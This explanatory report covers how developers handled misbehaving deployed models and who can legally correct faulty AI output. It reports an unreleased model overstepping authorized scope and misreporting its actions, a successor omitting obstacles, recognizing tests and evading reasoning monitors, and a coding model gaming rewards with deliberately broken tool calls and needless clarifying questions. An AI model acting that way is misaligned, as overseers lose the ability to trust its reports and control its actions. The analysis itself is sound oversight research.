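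The developer also has to retest everything else. A gender-bias patch weakened a toxicity patch, a cybersecurity filter interrupted harmless programming, and Fable 5 handled some conversations about self-harm worse than earlier models did. Software engineers also rerun old tests after a change, but they can often limit them to the parts the change could affect. In a model, almost any behaviour may depend on the weights that training changed, so the developer can't safely skip a test just because its subject seems unrelated.

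## What developers did when deployed models misbehaved

Some faults get past every test, and the developer learns of them from users. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to show how long the response took. Most of the information comes from the companies involved, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and outsiders cannot check much of it because the training data and weights are private.

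### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

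The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI spent more of that time detecting the problem than fixing it.

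The problem came from the reward signals used to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two planned changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by

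$$0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$$

With both, it falls behind:

$$0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$$

A team that tested each change separately would approve both.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results were good both on its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and sycophancy can make people like a model more.

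The rollback also discarded the rest of the update, presumably including planned improvements such as fresher data. If Fendorol's new dose limit had arrived with that data, the rollback would have brought back the old limit of 40 mg. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and it was still testing further fixes for sycophancy after the rollback.

The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials look good, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

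### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

One version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Bad instructions caused two incidents there within two months.

The first incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. Grok started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. In a statement the next day, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

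The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when an update to the software around the model restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning and disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., at least three hours later and 16 hours after the update went live.

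To find the cause, the team used ablation, removing parts of the system and watching what changed. In the statement reproduced in Willison (2025), they identified three lines in Grok's instructions: don't be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, reflect the tone and language of the post being answered, and reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these lines in place, Grok matched the hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused to join in.

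Removing lines from a prompt resembles ordinary debugging, but it is slow because replies vary from run to run and each version needs many trials. Testing every combination of $n$ suspect lines requires $2^n$ versions, which is eight for three lines but more than a billion for thirty. A team that removes one line at a time can miss a harmful combination.

xAI published its explanation late on Friday, July 11, and said it had removed the old code and restructured the system. It blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. The ablations support only part of that. If the behavior stopped when the lines went, the lines were necessary for it, but a different model given the same lines might have been merely rude. The weights probably contributed too.

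The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is also sceptical and traces the incident to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the chatbot. The replacement prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if solid evidence supported them. The newly released Grok 4 also still searched for Musk's posts at times before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and xAI said it intended to correct this in the model itself.

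The safeguards promised in May concerned employees editing the prompt, so they may not have covered the July failure, in which a software update restored old text. A review of new wording would not necessarily catch that.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the third fault, a habit the company's models developed of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The case is unusually useful because the fault was mostly harmless, so OpenAI had little reason to be guarded about it.

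In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look alarming at the time, and the model kept mentioning goblins.

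They became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Comparing mentions per response in Nerdy and in everything else gives

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

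The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of the creature words. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without those words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher, which nobody had intended.

The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, which accounted for a third of the mentions even though the reward applied only with that personality. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though they were much rarer without the personality.

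Training on model-written text then reinforced it. Developers often fine-tune a model on selected answers from earlier training, and some of those answers mentioned goblins. OpenAI found many such mentions in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The same process could pass on a factual mistake. If a developer reused an assistant's old answers about painkillers as training text, the next model could learn Fendorol's outdated limit from them.

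OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement, and goblin mentions in the deployed GPT-5.4 dropped. For future models, it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy personality.

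OpenAI therefore added an instruction against the habit for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command for people who wanted the goblins back. The command copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the remaining instructions.

### The withheld model

The last of the four faults never reached the public. On September 28, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

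*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorized and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. The *Journal*, quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), described a model that went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

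These faults seem to have come with an improvement, as the new model was less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to update a patient's chart and the agent finds the record locked. A lazy agent stops there, and an overreaching one looks for another login. The hospital wants an agent that asks how to proceed. Training that rewards finished tasks favours the overreaching agent, unless another part of the training penalizes overreach.

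Withholding a model is the simplest correction, if tests catch the fault in time. When OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, users kept GPT-6 Astra, and nobody had to undo anything. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI did not cancel the whole 6.1 series. On October 26, it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes safety tests for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, some of them on deceptive interactions with users.

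OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. The model's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), has a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of work as an agent, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

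That omission is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI appears to have released GPT-6.2 Astra with part of the problem unfixed. These findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, so how much OpenAI had improved on the cancelled model is harder to tell. The similar scores on agent tests suggest that overstepping had returned to roughly GPT-6 Astra's level.

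The scores are also less trustworthy than before. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A good result is weaker evidence when the model may have behaved well because it recognized the test, though Mowshowitz's conclusion that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground may be too strong.

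### Response times compared

The May 2025 change to Grok is missing from this table because xAI's statement timed the change but not the repair.

| Incident | How the fault came to light | Quickest fix | Work on the cause | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Monitoring and user feedback, about two days after the rollout | New system prompt on Sunday night; rollback from Monday, about 24 hours | Early explanation within a week; new training fixes still in testing | Any sycophancy in the earlier version |
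| Grok, July 2025 | xAI saw bad replies the next morning | Bot disabled 16 hours after the update | Three lines identified and removed, announced within four days | Searches for Musk's posts; encouragement of politically incorrect claims |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | User complaints, then a word count | Personality retired after about four months | Reward removed and data filtered for later models | The habit in GPT-5.5, with an instruction against it in Codex |
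| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests before release | Release cancelled | Successor released about seven weeks later | More omitted obstacles than in GPT-6 Astra |

Instructions, shutdowns and rollbacks took hours or days. Anthropic took 18 days from the suspension to announce its emergency classifier for Claude Fable 5. Changes to training took longer still. Tracing the goblins took about four months, and Anthropic's work on blackmail took several months.

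The cause was easier to find than one would expect from the four months it took. For much of that time, nobody was in a hurry to explain the goblins, and the search narrowed quickly once OpenAI looked at which personalities used the word. The delay afterward was harder to avoid, because a model already in training had absorbed the habit, and finding the cause did not remove it from the model's weights.

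A rollback works only if an earlier version is good enough to return to. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o. But the goblins had been increasing since GPT-5.1, so going back one version from GPT-5.5 would have reduced them without eliminating them, and users would have lost GPT-5.5's other improvements. The older a fault is, the more improvements a rollback has to undo to remove it. A rollback would not help with Fendorol, because every earlier version also learned the 40 mg limit.

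Prompts can be the quickest way to repair a model and also the quickest way to break one. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing its instructions, and a change to Grok's instructions caused both of its incidents. The speed comes from skipping training and, often, much of the testing that goes with it. A company could limit the damage by giving each new prompt to a small share of users first. If only 1 percent of Grok's traffic had received the July update, 16 hours of faulty replies would have amounted to

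$$16 \times 60 \times 0.01 \approx 10$$

minutes at full traffic, although with fewer bad replies in circulation xAI might also have taken longer to notice. A small trial does not help if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when its trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

All of these times come from incidents that somebody noticed and a company or newspaper chose to describe. Companies can keep quiet about other incidents unless the law requires them to report them. The three faults that reached the public were also easy to detect. Anyone could recognize praise for Hitler, and OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a word search. If an assistant gave the wrong dose for a single painkiller in a calm and helpful tone, the error would be harder to notice. Patients would have no reason to complain, so it could last for months before anyone started on a fix that takes an hour.

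## Who must correct a model, and which copies are reached

After a developer notices a wrong dose in a model's output and works out a fix, it still has to get the fix to every copy of the model. The many copies of a popular model may be on the developer's servers, on customers' servers, or with people the developer doesn't know about. Several laws require somebody to correct false or dangerous output, but the party responsible is often unable to do so.

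### One fix and five kinds of copy

Suppose the assistant that gives the wrong limit for Fendorol runs as a hosted service, and its developer has also published the weights of one version. The table shows who must correct the limit to 20 mg and which copies each correction reaches, starting with the developer.

| Copy | Who can apply the new limit | Who could notice that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
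| Hosted service | The developer, for all users at once | The developer, by asking the question |
| Customer's pinned snapshot | The customer, by adding a prompt or document or by changing version; the developer, through a filter | The developer, which sees the version named in each request |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | The customer, by adding a prompt or by training again on a newer model | The customer, if it tests for the dose |
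| Open-weight download | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs it, if they know which model it came from |
| Model trained on the assistant's outputs | That model's maker | Perhaps nobody |

A pinned snapshot can stay wrong for a long time. If the new limit had arrived with Claude Fable 5.1's training data, a customer could have stayed on Fable 5, which lacked it, for more than nine months, until that model's earliest retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail, so customers must eventually switch. Users can object to losing a model, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

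Fine-tuning makes it even harder for a customer to leave an old model, because the customer trained its additions to work with that snapshot's weights. To move to a corrected version, the customer must repeat the training and the tests. The developer can see that the customized version exists but has no particular reason to test its answers about painkillers.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Download counts show how often people fetched the file but not where it is running.

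A model trained on the assistant's outputs is even harder for the developer to correct. It could inherit the 40 mg limit from answers collected before the fix, as OpenAI's later models inherited the goblins. This depends on what its maker asked the assistant, since a collection of programming answers would hardly mention Fendorol. The developer cannot easily check, because it may not know that the other model exists. A maker who collected the answers in violation of the developer's terms is also unlikely to report a mistake in them.

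### Chinese models inside American companies

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees describes how copies of a model can go untracked when a company downloads it once, adapts it, renames it and builds it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs compare this with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than equipment.

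IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures that Airbnb and DoorDash supplied to the investigation. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs its own customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore has no customer account it could use to send Airbnb a safety notice, and Airbnb can't demand a repair under a contract.

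DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months. If Airbnb needed as long, a fault that appeared in one exchange in 10,000 would occur about

$$\frac{80{,}000 \times 180}{10{,}000} = 1{,}440$$

times before the replacement was ready. Airbnb could prevent many of these cases sooner with an instruction or a filter, since it runs the service itself.

The chairs want American companies to use American models, and that affects how they present the risk. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That forecast relies on the comparison with Huawei and ZTE. DoorDash's six-month timeline is much shorter, even though the model was embedded in a larger system. The difficulty of reaching every copy is not specific to Chinese models, because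 Meta would have just as much trouble finding every hospital that runs a customized Llama model.

The chairs also note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That could leave American users with an old version and no corrected one to download. They add that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a recent open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Whoever downloads an open-weight model can therefore decline a safety fix or remove it.

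### The right to have false information corrected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It would not apply to Fendorol's dose limit, but it might help a doctor if the assistant falsely describes her as having lost her licence.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the regulation requires a controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives the person the data describes a right to have it corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have it erased in certain circumstances. Under Article 19, the controller must also pass the correction on to everyone it disclosed the data to,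 unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that has published its model's weights could probably rely on that exception, since it does not know who has them.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes the case of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was not possible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him, which it argued would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

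The other complaint, by noyb (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. He asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate answers about him. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that by then ChatGPT had started searching the web when asked about people and had stopped repeating the story.

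Neither complaint has led to a decision. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Austria's authority attempted a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone. By January 2025 the case was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and by October 2026 noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed it as pending after two years and five months. Holmen's complaint also went to Ireland, where noyb listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. Under the GDPR, one authority takes the lead on a company with a European base, and OpenAI established its base in Dublin. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argued that the Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real control over the model.

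The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, which summarizes a joint investigation by four Canadian regulators, reports that OpenAI can now block specific details about a public figure and leave the rest available. OpenAI developed this ability, which is part of what it had said was impossible, while the complaints were pending. It handles correction requests by having the model search the web for current public information about the person and use it in the answer. It has also retired its early ChatGPT models, which the regulators found it had trained in breach of Canadian privacy law.

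Blocking and searching leave the weights as they were, and a search may find little about someone like Holmen, who has no public role.

### Whether a blocked answer counts as a corrected one

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks texts into fragments and turns them into numbers, which in its view no longer refer to particular people. A person's rights would then apply to the answers a service gives, but not to the weights. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, defended this approach in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He compared it with the treatment of search engines, which can be made to remove a result about someone while the original page stays online. He added that constant retraining would be expensive and might not work well, because a model's errors are a matter of probability.

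In response to a consultation by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, many developers said that retraining a model to remove a person's data was impractical or technically infeasible. They preferred to filter the model's outputs.

Critics of blocking argue that it hides an error without correcting it. In noyb's view, the GDPR applies to data that a company holds internally as much as to data it shares. Other critics of the Hamburg position argue that if a model can produce a person's date of birth, it must contain the date in some form. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* concludes that the major models cannot uphold people's rights, and that the technology's novelty does not excuse this. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a position between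 Hamburg's and that of its critics. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to examine each model.

Warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes has even less support as a remedy. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes an EDPB task force, which found such transparency useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

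Research on how models store facts does not fully support either side. Hochman and colleagues' tests suggest that the weights do hold something that works like a fact about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. But the story about Holmen was probably invented from general patterns of crime reporting and a few true details, in which case there may be no false record to erase. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and proposes testing whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would surely appear factual, because it includes ages, a date and a prison sentence.

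Whether a block is enough also depends on what the person wants. Holmen wants the story to stop, so a reliable block would give him most of what he needs. The public figure wanted ChatGPT to give his correct birthday, and a block would only stop it from giving any date. Supplying the right date through search or an instruction comes closer to rectification, if the model still gives that date when users reword the question.

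Applying rights to a model's outputs works best when one company controls both the model and the service, and Christakis limited his argument to that situation. If the weights leave the company, the output block stays on the company's servers, and a hospital running its own copy could get the false story again.

Making the data more accurate before training would help every copy of a model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, recommends that developers collect personal data from reliable sources, record its date and validate it before training. This could prevent some errors inherited from the data, but it cannot stop a model from inventing a crime or update facts that change after training.

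Regulators have rarely imposed formal penalties. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), also by Christakis, reports that a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI on March 18, 2026. The fine had been the only final decision by any European authority about the period of ChatGPT's launch. Informal pressure achieved more. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, though none of these corrects false statements about people.

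### Corrective duties under the EU AI Act

Hamburg's authority expected the EU's AI Act to close the gap left by its reading of the GDPR, because the Act lets the European Commission have an unlawful model removed from the market. The Act also requires companies to correct faulty systems, but most of those duties have not started because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

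| Duty or power | Who is affected | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, and inform distributors and deployers | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died | Providers of high-risk systems | In effect from the same dates, when the rules defining high-risk systems start |
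| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Demand changes to a model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission, acting against developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2026 |

A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organization that uses it in its work. A serious incident requires actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. If the assistant told thousands of patients to take 40 mg of Fendorol and none fell ill, the provider would have no health incident to report.

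In December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties would not help with Fendorol even if patients fell ill. Medical-device law might help if the assistant qualifies as a device, because manufacturers already have to correct or recall faulty devices. Even after 2028, the high-risk rules will mostly not apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless someone significantly changes their design, so a company with an old assistant would have a legal reason to leave it as it is.

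The duties already in force apply to fewer models than one might think. The Act presumes systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, which is below the threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model individually, its developer would have no duty to report incidents, however many hospitals used it.

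Someone who fine-tunes such a model rarely takes over the developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for this at a third of the original training computation, in this case $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The document training for a single claim, estimated earlier, took about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than 1/100,000 of that threshold.

Recall also has limits. The Commission can make a developer remove an open-weight model from a download site, but the copies on other people's computers will still work.

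### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model, mainly when they built it from data they should not have collected or kept. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled claims that it had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. It had to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

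If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the benefit of having used them. Unlearning may suppress what a model has learned without removing it, so destroying the whole model avoids having to prove that the unwanted part is gone.

The same reasoning is much harder to apply to a large language model. Everalbum lost a tool with one purpose, but a developer ordered to delete a leading assistant could lose a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its users would lose much accurate knowledge along with the unlawful part. The EDPB's 2024 opinion allows European authorities to order a model's deletion too, but they must consider whether a milder measure would be enough, as it almost certainly would be for one false birthday.

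Deletion orders also have a different aim from correction. The FTC acted because of how the companies had obtained or used data, not because a model's output was false. If the assistant learned the 40 mg limit from a leaflet that was accurate and lawfully available at the time, these cases offer no basis for ordering deletion of the assistant.

An order also does not automatically reach copies held by others. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them and, unusually, to direct third parties to do the same. That works when the company knows who received the material, but the developer of an open-weight model could not contact everyone who had downloaded it.

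### Responsibility when several parties control the repair

German courts have started to hold companies responsible for the chatbot answers they present to the public. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarizes a case in which the chatbot on a medical practice's website wrongly described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. On May 12, 2026, an appeal court in Hamm held the company that ran the site responsible, and said it would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

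In another German case, described by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court held xAI liable for a false and defamatory post by Grok. The company operated Grok's account on X and had presented the statement as its own. xAI also made the model, so the court did not have to distinguish between developer and deployer.

The Hamm ruling in effect separated them, which has practical advantages. A patient can find the clinic whose website gave the wrong answer much more easily than the developer of the model behind it. The clinic can also act quickly by changing the prompt, adding a document or switching the chatbot off. But it may be unable to repair the weights, and its fix doesn't help other clinics that use the same model. If courts hold only the deployer responsible, the developer has less reason to fix the fault for everyone.

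Responses to the ICO's consultation showed the same disagreement. One large developer argued that deployers should be mainly responsible for people's data rights, while other respondents put the main responsibility on developers.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a software firm fine-tunes them into a medical assistant, and a hospital uses the assistant with its own documents. A hospital pharmacist notices that the assistant gives the wrong limit for Fendorol. The hospital can add the regulator's notice to its documents the same day. The software firm can retrain its version and warn its other customers, if it hears about the problem. The developer can correct the next release, which the firm may or may not adopt.

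Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, and if they cover the assistant, a hospital that sees a serious risk will have to tell the software firm and stop using the system. If the firm finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it will have to correct or withdraw it and inform the other hospitals. The firm's connection to the developer is weaker than its connection to the hospitals, because it may have downloaded the weights without a contract, as Airbnb and DoorDash did.

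A sensible arrangement would match each party's duty to what it controls. The hospital would stop the harmful answer, the firm would repair its version and notify its customers, and the developer would publish known faults where anyone using the weights could find them. The firm would also have to record which model its product came from, so that it could tell which published faults applied to it. This arrangement depends on every party staying in business. If the software firm closes, the hospital can keep the notice in the prompt or switch the assistant off, but it may have nobody to ask for a new version.

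## Whether fixed or frequently updated models are easier to oversee

A hospital whose software supplier has closed may be left with a model that never changes. There are good arguments both that this makes the model more dangerous and that it makes the model safer to rely on. Oversight here means being able to find out what a model does, and to change it or stop using it when it is wrong.

### Why slow updates weaken oversight

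Finding a fault is of limited use if nobody can fix it. A pharmacist may discover that the assistant still gives 40 mg for Fendorol, but the weights will encode the same answer the next day. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning (training that continues throughout a model's life), attributes the problem to how developers usually teach a model to behave, in one pass over a fixed set of preferred answers. To add a correction later, they must repeat the whole process, which is impractical when a regulation changes or someone finds a new fault.

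The time and money needed to change a model's weights also affect which repairs developers attempt. If changing the weights takes months, a line in the system prompt starts to look like a complete fix, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5. But the fault remains for anyone who uses the model without that line. An expensive repair also gives developers a motive to argue that the fault isn't serious.

Rare updates tend to be large. When a developer releases months of changes together and something goes wrong, any of them could be the cause, and a rollback discards them all. If the developer released each small change separately, it would usually find the cause in the latest batch of data, and rolling back one version would undo very little.

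A faster repair also limits the harm. Suppose people ask the assistant about Fendorol 10,000 times a day and 2 percent of the answers are wrong. The assistant would give about 42 wrong answers if the repair took five hours, and 36,000 if it took six months.

The survey suggests penalizing departures from earlier, approved versions to keep old behavior intact while adding new rules. Editing and unlearning methods penalize unwanted changes in much the same way. The penalty can protect only behavior that the training examples bring out.

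### Why fixed weights strengthen it

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so a hospital can rely on checks it made in January until the weights change, and then it has to check again. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that every further round of fine-tuning risks weakening a model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless. Factual corrections are at risk too, as O'Neill and colleagues showed with twenty successive facts.

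Fixed weights also let other people repeat a result. If a patient asks a model about a dose, takes 40 mg and falls ill, an investigator can put the same question to the same snapshot a thousand times and count the wrong answers. If the model has changed thirty times since, and nobody kept the old versions, the investigator has only the transcript. Even a fixed model varies its answers, so repetition is never perfect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a comparison of ChatGPT versions in which an unchanged version disagreed with itself 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time.

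The strongest argument for fixed weights may be that making a model's beliefs easy to correct also makes it easy to plant new ones. A government could pressure a company to change what its model says about a war, or an employee could make such a change without being asked. With fixed weights, anyone who wants to change the beliefs stored in them must produce a new version, which others can compare with the old one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a continually learning model could drift into unsafe behavior because malicious users poison its training data or further training accidentally undoes its safety training.

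The two arguments partly concern different overseers. Fast updates mostly help the developer, who can see faults and fix them, while fixed weights mostly help outsiders, who need the model to stay the same while they examine it. Developers could satisfy both groups by testing updates as fast as they make them, controlling who can start one, and keeping a public record, but so far few do all three.

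### A model retrained every five hours

The company behind the programming tool Cursor already updates a model's weights several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of real users. The company first used the technique on another model, Tab.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Software turns users' reactions into reward signals, and reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights. The company releases the new checkpoint if automated tests, including its own CursorBench, show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages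 fell by 3.13 percent.

The process has also taught Composer two bad habits. The team had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward before the model stopped editing almost entirely.

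Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because a programmer will complain if the task isn't done, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is plausible for programming but less so for medicine, where patients may not notice a wrong dose. Users can also reward the wrong behavior, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Cursor's measures also concern whether the code was useful, so they provide little evidence about whether safety behavior survives hundreds of updates.

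### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an update corrects Fendorol's limit but 2 percent of answers are still wrong. By the same calculation as for safety tests, the chance that 100 independent questions all miss the fault is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percent. Reducing that to 5 percent takes 149 questions.

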